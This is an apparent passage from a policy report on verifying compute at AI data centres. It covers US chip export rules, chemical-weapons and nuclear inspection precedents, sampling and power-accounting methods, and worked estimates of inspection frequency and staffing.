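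Almost none of this took effect in practice. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the new administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule. The rule nevertheless stayed in the federal regulations, so anyone who looked up the conditions during those eighteen months would have found what appeared to be current law. A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, even though officials had instructions to ignore it.

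A new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It also removed the data-centre authorisation, according to the law firms Holland & Knight (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) and Katten (*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had expected only about ten applications when it launched the scheme. Because it is unclear whether BIS approved any data centre or officials carried out any on-site reviews before the scheme ended, future drafters can borrow its wording but cannot cite it as a system that worked.

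### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department returned to the idea of site visits in a draft rule in March 2026, then withdrew the draft. The rule that took effect in November relies mainly on licences and customer checks. It deals with companies that rent computing power from a data centre in another country without taking delivery of any chips.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. That is equal to about 1.5% of the accelerators at the example site, and fewer would be needed if the chips were newer.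 BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between buildings.

Much of the checking falls to the supplier. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the supplier to obtain records of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. This gives a chip seller a strong reason to ask questions, but the seller also wants the sale and has no right to enter the data centre.

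The rule also applies to the data centre's operator, even if it had no part in importing the chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer that needs its approval. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

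The new rule changes what an end-use check has to establish. Previously, an officer could do much of the job by confirming that the right chips were in the right building. Now a breach can occur without the chips moving, if a customer in Shanghai starts renting them. The officer therefore needs the customer list and a record of how much capacity each customer has. Even these may not be enough, because the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains a model for a Chinese company. To detect this, the officer would have to ask whom the model is for.

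The new licence requirement covers only data centres abroad, and even there BIS's authority is uncertain. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The rule relies on a broad reading of an old law, and courts have been less sympathetic to such readings since *Loper Bright*. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

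### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give BIS a clearer duty to find out where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify their location. Acceptable methods would include site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and a signal that the chip sends when it connects to a network, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

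Inspections will probably lose that competition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that the signal was the cheapest of the three, and MIT Technology Review described it as the hardest to evade. A sworn statement is easy to obtain but depends on the honesty of the person who signs it. Inspectors might still be useful where a signal stops or seems to come from the wrong country, since someone would have to visit the site, but this would mean a few visits for cause rather than a regular programme.

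In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected to the bill, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March, and the Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to keep the bill in the final text, and that it had changed very little. Congress still had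 to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for decades.

Under the Act, BIS would know where a chip is, but not what it is computing or for whom. The Act also would not let officials switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to confirm it had a licence to operate before it connected.

### Chemical-weapons inspectors in American plants

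BIS also escorts foreign inspectors around private American chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients are also used in products such as inks, plastics and pesticides. Member countries therefore declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals, and inspectors from the OPCW in The Hague visit a selection of them. AI regulators face a similar difficulty with accelerators, which can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

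The OPCW has no direct power over an American company. Each member sets up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In the United States this is the State Department, while BIS leads the team that hosts visits to private plants. The host team prepares the company, accompanies the inspectors throughout, and settles disputes over what they may see. The inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and may ask for samples.

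An American plant owner also keeps the protection of the Fourth Amendment. Under the Senate's terms for approving the treaty, if the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant before the inspectors can enter. The treaty also lets a member that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection of any site there. If the owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant. No member asked for one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work.

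The treaty limits the burden of routine visits. For plants handling chemicals in its second-highest risk category, the OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice, may stay for up to 96 hours, and may visit the same site no more than twice a year. For lower-risk plants, it must give at least 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24 hours. Annual visits to a country's lower-risk plants are also capped at three plus 5% of the number declared, up to a maximum of 20. If an AI treaty copied that formula, a country with 40 declared data centres would receive at most five visits a year.

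Managed access protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty describes the methods most fully for challenge inspections. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random.

Some of the measures on the treaty's list would suit a data centre well. An inspector could choose 20 of the example site's 700 racks at random. A program could search the training logs and report only whether any run had crossed a threshold, much as a chemical test reports only whether a banned substance is present. But the list also allows the host to log off its computers. Logging off hides little of what inspectors come to see at a chemical plant, but it could hide everything they come to see at a data centre. An AI agreement would therefore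 have to state which computer records the host may never withhold.

Congress added its own restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. Other members can cite these exceptions to justify their own. If the United States kept the same right of refusal in an AI treaty, China would almost certainly insist on it too, and the sites of most interest might be the first closed to inspectors.

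The Act also forbids EPA and OSHA staff to accompany the OPCW's inspectors, probably because companies did not want a chemical-weapons inspection to lead to a fine for an unrelated problem such as a leaking pipe. Combining AI checks with air or safety inspections can likewise make a company less willing to let inspectors in.

### Nuclear inspectors and the consent of states

IAEA inspectors have the most experience of politically sensitive sites, and they too depend on consent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Each country then signs its own agreement with the agency. The country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check those accounts against what they can measure on site. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar accounting method for data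 centres, which would track chip-hours instead of grams of nuclear material.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. It gives inspectors access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for another purpose. A country has to accept the protocol separately, and some have not.

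The treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, to accept safeguards. The United States accepts them voluntarily under an agreement in force since 1980. It gives the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear facilities, leaving out any with direct significance for national security, and the agency chooses which to inspect. This precedent would be awkward for AI, because the countries with the largest data centres are also nuclear-weapon states and might expect the same freedom to choose which facilities to list.

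Governments can also withdraw their consent. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended access the agency had relied on. The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, but its board can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

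### Why an AI inspection would need a new agreement

Neither body could add data centres to its inspections. The OPCW's inspectors check declarations about toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot be read to cover AI accelerators. To amend the treaty, a majority of its members would have to vote in favour and none against, and every country that voted in favour would then have to ratify the change.

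The IAEA is slightly more flexible, because its statute lets it apply safeguards to a country's activities at that country's request. But those activities must be in the field of atomic energy, so a government could not invite the agency to inspect a training run. For example, if the developer of the planned campus in Carson County, Texas, builds the proposed reactors, the United States could put them on its list and IAEA inspectors could check the fuel, but they would have no authority over the data centre that the reactors were powering.

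Countries could write a new AI agreement that borrowed the OPCW's host teams and limits on visits, or the IAEA's accounting. Each country would still need its own law to let inspectors into private companies' facilities. In the United States, BIS would be a natural host because it already knows the export rules for chips and has spent years escorting foreign inspectors. The process would be slow, judging by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993. Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998, and OPCW inspectors first entered a private American plant in 2000.

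## What an inspector could establish on site

Suppose a legislature has settled the legal questions, and an inspector arrives at the example site with authority to see whatever the job requires. The AI developer there has declared that it has 50,000 accelerators and that its largest training run last month used 8 × 10^24 operations, a little under the EU's compute threshold. An official from almost any inspectorate could check the number of accelerators in a few days with a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The size of the training run is much harder to check, because the building would look the same if the run had been twice as large.

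### Power and the floor plan

An inspector can start with the electricity meter. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called power accounting, in which the inspector works out how much power the declared chips should use and compares that figure with what the site draws.

Of the 140 megawatts that the example site draws at its peak, 100 reach the computers, or 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the servers, storage and network. This fits current equipment. The first two Abilene buildings have about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per accelerator, and an NVL72 rack draws at least 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, not counting storage and the network between racks. Nvidia's older H100 needs less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each.

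The inspector has to know whether a power figure covers the whole site or only the computers. If 100 megawatts were the total for a site with an overhead factor of 1.2, only about 83 megawatts would reach the computers, or roughly 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator. That figure is also plausible, so the inspector could not detect the mistake from the arithmetic.

A large mismatch between the declared equipment and the metered power needs an explanation. If the developer had declared only 25,000 accelerators, the same meter reading would work out at 4 kilowatts per accelerator, far more than any of this equipment uses. The halls might contain thousands of ordinary servers or thousands of undeclared accelerators. An extra 1,000 accelerators would probably go unnoticed, because they would use only about 2 megawatts, and a data centre's power use can vary by much more than that during training. When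 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts at a time.

Power accounting works best at a site with one kind of chip. The example site's 100 megawatts could run 50,000 newer accelerators or about 77,000 H100s, so the method is difficult to use at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. A power reading is most conclusive when it is close to zero. If a regulator ordered a site to stop work, an inspector could confirm that the accelerators were off by checking both the grid supply and the backup generators.

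The inspector can then walk through the halls with the floor plan, check that each one contains what the plan shows, and ask about any large cable or coolant pipe that leads somewhere else. An energy, fire or air inspector could do all this after a day or two of training, mostly on distinguishing IT power from total power and recognising an accelerator rack.

### Counting the accelerators

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection of exported chips could work. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory. They photograph the equipment checked and report any discrepancies.

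Inspectors need a reliable list of chips to check against. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A law on domestic sites would have to require companies to keep such logs.

Nobody has to check all 50,000 accelerators. Let f be the fraction of declared accelerators that are missing. One random check has a probability f of landing on a missing accelerator and 1 − f of landing on one that is there. The probability that n checks all land on accelerators that are there is (1 − f)^n. The probability P of finding at least one missing accelerator is therefore:

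P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Solving for n gives the number of checks, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one:

- If 1% are missing (500 accelerators), n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 300 checks.
- If 0.1% are missing (50 accelerators), n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000 checks.

The formula allows for picking the same accelerator twice. An inspector who avoids repeats needs slightly fewer checks, about 2,900 in the second case. The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed. At a site with 500,000 accelerators, about 300 checks would still be enough to detect that 1% were missing, although 1% would then be 5,000 chips.

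At two minutes a check, 300 checks take ten hours and 2,900 take about 97 hours. Each check would probably take longer if the inspector had to open a server to read a label. The sample size needed depends on the rule being enforced. Fifty accelerators would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, so an AI regulator could reasonably settle for 300 checks. An export-control officer might want the larger sample, because 50 smuggled chips are already a serious breach.

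The sample also has to come from the whole list. An inspector might find it easier to pick 20 racks and check all 1,440 accelerators in them. That would work well if the missing accelerators came from all over the site, but if they made up seven complete racks, the inspector would have only about a 19% chance of picking any of those seven. Counting every rack first would solve the problem, and one person could walk past all 700 in an afternoon.

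By looking on the floor for accelerators on the list, an inspector can detect missing ones but not undeclared ones. To find undeclared accelerators, the inspector picks rack positions at random and checks whether the accelerator in each is on the list. The same formula applies, with f as the fraction of accelerators on the floor that are undeclared.

Some discrepancies will be innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware faults. The example site would replace about 225 a year at that rate. If each repair took a month, 19 accelerators would be away from their racks on a typical day. An inspector looking for a shortfall of 50 would first have to account for those 19.

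A serial number on a label is weak proof that the chip behind it is genuine. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that people accused of smuggling servers to China had used dummy equipment to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm who their escorts are, check that the equipment works, and look for signs of tampering on the labels. A stronger test would verify a running chip's identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well it would withstand an attack by a government with physical access to the chip.

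Counting the accelerators suits existing inspectors better than any other check on them. BIS officers already match goods to paperwork, and a fire or workplace-safety inspector could learn to do the same in a few days. The cryptographic test would require a specialist, or at least a tool that a specialist had prepared.

### Network and cooling

Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, but chips that answer users can work in smaller groups. According to Scher and Thiergart, groups of dozens to low hundreds of chips can do this efficiently and need to exchange very little data. The example site can run one very large training job if fast links join all 700 racks, but it is poorly suited to one if only slow links join the groups.

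Cooling capacity sets a rough upper limit on computing, because nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. If a hall with 5 megawatts of declared computers has pumps and chillers for 30, the inspector should ask what the extra capacity is for. The operator may simply have built for later expansion.

An inspector can tell from the network and cooling equipment what a site could do, but not what it did last month, because the same cluster can train a model one day and answer users the next.

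Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre allowed only to run finished models should arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with links between the groups too slow for large training runs. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code. Ansari is more sceptical. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing other legitimate work. Scher and Thiergart accept that better methods of distributed training could defeat their proposal. They also think strict limits might prevent a site from handling images and video.

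A general inspector could compare the cabling with a diagram, but it would take a network engineer to judge how much data the network can carry, because the speed of a connection also depends on the switches and their settings.

### Computing records

To check the declared 8 × 10^24 operations, the inspector needs records of the jobs that ran on the accelerators. Cloud providers already keep much of this information for billing, including chip-hours, the types of accelerator and the network bandwidth each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for turning such records into a number of operations:

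operations = peak operations per second of one accelerator × utilisation × seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose the log shows that the run used 40,000 accelerators for 35 hours, or 126,000 seconds. Each accelerator at the example site has a peak speed of 5 × 10^15 operations per second.

- At 40% utilisation, the run used about 1.01 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold.
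- At 30%, it used about 7.6 × 10^24, well under it.

The developer's figure implies a utilisation of about 32%, which is believable. The inspector therefore could not confirm or disprove the declaration from the log, and would need a trustworthy measurement of utilisation. The rule would also have to define which operations count. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

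The log could also omit a run. Compute accounting would guard against this by limiting the chip-hours that the operator cannot explain. The example site has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. To rule out a hidden run of that size within the month, the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations would take 39%, so accounting for a little over 61% would be enough. This method is therefore far better at ruling out the largest runs than at enforcing a threshold that a big site can cross in about a day.

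Accounting for a chip-hour means showing that the chip was doing something other than AI training. Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But those results come from data centres with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against attempts to disguise training. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined developer could disguise it with a modest loss of speed. They suggest that an inspector first read the code while the site does approved work, and record the site's power and network use. Later inspectors could compare new readings with that record and ask to see the code again only if they differed substantially.

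Outside records help because the developer does not control them. A cloud company's invoice is fairly good evidence of chip-hours, since the customer had a reason to dispute any overcharge. The developer at the example site brought its own chips, so it has no such invoices. The best outside record at that site is the landlord's electricity bill, which does not show how much of the power went to training rather than other computing.

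A general inspector could collect a sealed copy of the logs and check that the hours add up, but only a specialist could judge whether the logs were complete or whether a job described as serving users was really training.

### Sampling chips for traces of training

Proposals to check training by sampling chips go back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During a large training run, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of that memory. Inspectors would later compare the snapshots from a random sample of chips with the developer's account of the training.

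A large run leaves traces on many chips, so an inspector can sample only a few. If a run used 40,000 of the example site's 50,000 accelerators, examining snapshots from two chosen at random would give a 96% chance of finding a chip that took part. The hard parts are making sure the chips save genuine snapshots and working out which run a snapshot came from. Ansari lists this kind of proof of training among the methods that still need research and development.

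Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10^25 operations once the world's supply of chips had grown for several more years. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The estimate is only a rough guide today, because inspectors have to take more samples as chips get faster and as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

Newer proposals rely less on trusting the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a whole cluster at the point where it connects to the outside world. The recording would provide raw evidence of how a site had used its chips, but inspectors would still need other tools to work out whether that use was allowed.

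Inspectors may find it easier to interview staff than to examine chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they will admit it. OSHA inspectors already interview workers in private. They could use questions written by a specialist to ask a technician which computing jobs had been running and whether anyone had told staff to leave something out of the log.

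### Whether the model is safe

A site visit cannot establish whether a model is safe, because that requires testing the model itself. A specialist on site could help by confirming that the file being tested is the one in use. Testers can do the rest remotely, though Scher and Thiergart note that it is still difficult to decide what to test and to get a model to show everything it can do.

Confirming how much computation a developer used does not show whether the model is dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that even if officials can verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly, they still need separate evidence that the rule reduces the danger. A developer can also change a model after the visit. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

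Inspectors can establish more about a model's security. Scher and Thiergart think it may be easy to check that a data centre could prevent chip theft, but harder to check that it could protect the model's weights, which a thief can copy without taking anything out of the building.

### How ready the studies think inspections are

Three of these studies rate how ready the different checks are. Their scales differ, so the table shows each study's own terms.

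| Check | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a site and counting chips | High feasibility, under 1 year | Currently deployable | Established, high effectiveness |
| Restricting the network between groups of chips | High feasibility, 1–2 years | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative on the chip | Not rated |
| Checking computing records | Medium feasibility, under 1 year | Currently deployable for providers' existing data | Novel, medium effectiveness |
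| Proving what a training run did | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years | Requires research and development | Not rated |

All three studies consider counting ready to use, mainly because it needs no new technology and inspectors in other fields already do similar work. But none tested an inspection. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Avellar and Grunewald relied on their own judgement, and Ansari relied on earlier publications.

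The disagreement over computing records is smaller than it looks because the ratings cover different things. Ansari rates the data that cloud companies already collect, while Avellar and Grunewald rate audits that use such data to enforce a limit on computing. Nobody yet carries out such audits for export control.

The studies differ more sharply over how much visits can achieve against a government determined to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six main methods of verification, which rely on security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips from outside, and information from people, and do not include site visits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because they think reliable checks on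 how the chips are used probably require it. They hope tamper-resistant features will eventually reduce the number of inspections.

Earlier studies also differ on how feasible inspections are. Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdles to periodic inspections, while Wasil and colleagues thought inspections needed some more research. Brundage and colleagues considered their highest level of assurance not yet feasible. That level requires much more of inspectors than a count, because it combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware.

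Cost also limits how widely governments can use visits. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. They give random return requests the same effectiveness rating as visits. In such a request, BIS would name a chip by its serial number and give the company a day or two to deliver it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. That could work for a few chips in Malaysia, but BIS would learn nothing about a site's layout or what its chips were doing.

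### Secrets and visitors

A visit can expose a company's secrets, and the later checks expose more than the earlier ones. An inspector who counts the chips learns how many the company has and how it arranges them. One who reads the job logs can learn the size of a new model and when the company is training it, and one who reads the code may learn how the company builds its models. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures a government could consider such code as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

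Model weights need the most protection, because a thief who copies them gets the product of the whole training run. Legal penalties for officials who disclose secrets would not recover stolen weights. An inspector who is counting chips does not need to see the weights. Sensible precautions would include leaving phones and storage devices at the gate, using the site's own camera, and letting the company's staff operate the computers while the inspector watches. These precautions would also protect the inspector from blame for a later leak.

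The evidence also needs protection after the visit. Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors upload photographs and screenshots of inventory records to a BIS database. This would help with the problem of missing files, which auditors found at BIS, but it would also put details of many valuable sites in one place for a thief to find.

A shared building holds the equipment and data of companies that have nothing to do with AI. The inspector should enter only the areas used by companies the law covers, and the operator should remove other customers' names from any records it hands over. A program that reported only whether any job crossed the threshold would keep the rest of the logs private, but the inspector would have to trust both the program and the records it searched. The company would want to be sure the program copied nothing else.

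Admitting visitors is a security risk. The company should confirm an inspector's identity with the agency, using contact details it already has, and the agency should carry out background checks on anyone who will see job logs. Most air and fire inspectors have no reason to hold a security clearance. For agreements between rival governments, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read code could live on site and have little contact with their home country. A domestic regulator could take lighter precautions, letting general inspectors read the meters and count the chips while a small group of vetted specialists handles the logs.

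## How often sites can be checked

The law, the size of the agency's staff and the purpose of the visit limit how often an inspector can check an AI data centre. Purpose matters more here than in most industries, because a count of accelerators is still useful months later, but a training run can start and finish between two visits. A schedule that would be strict for a chemical plant could miss most training runs.

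### Intervals in existing laws

The US Mine Act, as published by govinfo, requires at least four inspections a year for each underground mine and two for each surface mine. Each inspection must cover the entire mine and come without advance notice. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines with high levels of explosive or toxic gas more often, and also responds to complaints, according to MSHA's *Mine Inspections*. The gassiest mines get at least one spot inspection every five working days. The Act requires these spot inspections to come at irregular intervals, so the operator knows roughly how many to expect but not when.

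Other laws allow longer gaps or set no interval at all:

| Sites | Law or practice | Routine visits | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US underground mines | Mine Act | At least four a year | Spot inspections of gassy mines, complaints |
| US surface mines | Mine Act | At least two a year | Complaints |
| EU major-hazard sites, upper tier | Seveso III Directive | At least one a year, unless the authority has its own risk-based programme | Serious complaints, accidents and near misses |
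| EU major-hazard sites, lower tier | Seveso III Directive | At least one every three years, with the same exception | The same |
| EU industrial sites with emissions permits | Industrial Emissions Directive | Every one to three years, depending on risk | Within six months of finding an important breach |
| US drug plants | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | No fixed interval, but a schedule based on risk | For cause |
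| US nuclear power plants | NRC practice | Resident inspectors, plus visiting teams | After significant events |

The Seveso III Directive covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Authorities must visit upper-tier sites, which hold the most, at least once a year, and lower-tier sites at least once every three years. An authority can set longer intervals if it has systematically appraised the hazards of its sites, taking into account the possible effects on people and the environment and each site's record of compliance.

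The FDA used to have to inspect US drug plants every two years. Congress replaced that rule in 2012 with a schedule based on risk, partly because the rule applied only to domestic plants while a growing share of the country's drugs came from abroad. The FDA must now consider a plant's compliance history, the risks of the drugs it makes and whether anyone has inspected it in the past four years. An AI law with a fixed inspection interval could go out of date in the same way if training moved to sites it did not cover.

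The NRC has normally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. Its rules have required the operator to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and to make sure nobody announces their arrival. An executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, so these arrangements may change.

### How a fixed schedule protects companies

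A visit schedule set by statute limits officials' ability to punish or favour particular companies. If every site gets four visits a year, an official cannot order extra visits to a developer that has criticised the government, or skip visits to one with powerful friends.

US courts take the risk of excessive inspections seriously. In Patel, the Supreme Court imagined police searching a hotel's records ten times a day for three months without finding a violation. In Dewey, it upheld warrantless mine inspections partly because the Mine Act covered every mine and specified how often inspectors would come.

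A minimum number of visits gives sites only partial protection, because inspectors can still come more often. The Mine Act addresses this by requiring guidelines, based on stated criteria, for additional inspections. The junkyard law in Burger set no limit on the number of visits. The Supreme Court considered this a relevant weakness but not enough to invalidate the law, because the law as a whole limited the officers' discretion.

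An AI law would be easiest to defend if it set a minimum number of visits for every covered site and listed the grounds for any extra ones. It could also cap routine visits, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The cap should not apply to visits for cause. Otherwise, a company that reached the cap by June could not be inspected again until January.

An agency could give companies this protection without telling them the dates in advance, by promising one visit each quarter and using a computer to pick the day.

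### What the staff can deliver

OSHA has far too few inspectors to visit every workplace regularly. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US labour unions, counted 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces in its 2026 report, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. At that staffing level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect each of its workplaces once, up from 84 years in 1991.

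The Labor Department's inspector general gave a higher count of 736 OSHA inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The two counts may cover different dates or kinds of staff, but both show the agency shrinking.

OSHA concentrates on deaths, complaints and dangerous industries, so the 191-year figure does not predict the wait at any particular workplace. A data centre under construction is much more likely to be visited than a low-risk office. Inspecting a few large AI sites would also add very little to the total number of inspections. Federal and state agencies carried out 96,956 workplace inspections in 2006, and one visit to each of the 99 data centres listed by Epoch AI would have added about 0.1%. However, visits to AI sites would take longer and need different skills.

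A statutory schedule does not guarantee enough inspectors. Common Dreams quotes the AFL-CIO as saying that MSHA has too few inspectors to visit each mine as often as the law requires. In fiscal year 2000, MSHA carried out about 20,000 regular inspections at 15,000 mines. Two visits to each mine would have required 30,000 inspections, but inspectors visit seasonal and intermittent mines less often, which explains at least part of the difference.

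European authorities have also fallen short. Over one three-year period, they inspected an average of 58% of upper-tier Seveso sites each year. The figure was 79% after excluding countries whose own risk-based programmes allow longer gaps between inspections.

The number of inspectors that an AI programme needs is easy to estimate:

inspectors = sites × visits per site per year × inspector-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year

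Suppose there are 200 sites, about twice as many as Epoch AI covered worldwide in late 2026, and inspectors visit each one four times a year. Each visit takes 20 inspector-days, such as four people for a working week. An inspector spends 150 days a year in the field and the other 110 or so weekdays on preparation, reports, training and leave.

- 200 × 4 × 20 = 16,000 inspector-days a year
- 16,000 ÷ 150 = about 107 inspectors

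The 107 inspectors needed would be about a sixth of the AFL-CIO's count of federal OSHA inspectors, but nearly ten times the 11 export control officers that BIS had abroad during its audit. If each inspector cost $250,000 a year including travel and overheads, the programme would cost about $27 million a year. Two sites like the example would owe about that much in Virginia electricity tax each year. Finding 107 people with the right skills would therefore be a bigger problem than money, and AI companies would also want to hire some of them.

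The result depends heavily on what inspectors do during a visit. A team that only counts accelerators might need five inspector-days instead of 20:

| Visits per site per year | Inspectors needed at 5 days a visit | Inspectors needed at 20 days a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | 107 |
| 12 | 80 | 320 |

Two resident inspectors at every site would require 400 people. Stationing them only at the 20 largest sites would take 40.

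### The chance of arriving during a training run

Consider a site with 50,000 accelerators that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. This is half the speed assumed for the example site, so its training runs last twice as long and an inspector has a better chance of arriving during one. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several US proposals, would take about 23 days:

- 50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 operations per second
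- 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^19) = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Now suppose that inspectors come at random times, at an average rate of r visits a year, and that the run lasts T years. Divide the run into n very short periods. The chance of a visit in any one of them is rT/n, so the chance of no visit in any of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that at least one visit falls within the run is therefore:

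P = 1 − exp(−rT)

For the 23-day run, T is 23 ÷ 365, or about 0.063. One visit a year gives a 6% chance, four visits give 22%, and twelve give 53%. The table also covers three runs at the faster example site, the longest of which is about the size of Grok 4's training run.

| Training run | Length | 1 visit a year | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, example site | 28 hours | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
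| 10^26 operations, example site | 12 days | 3% | 12% | 32% |
| 10^26 operations, slower site | 23 days | 6% | 22% | 53% |
| 5 × 10^26 operations, example site | 58 days | 15% | 47% | 85% |

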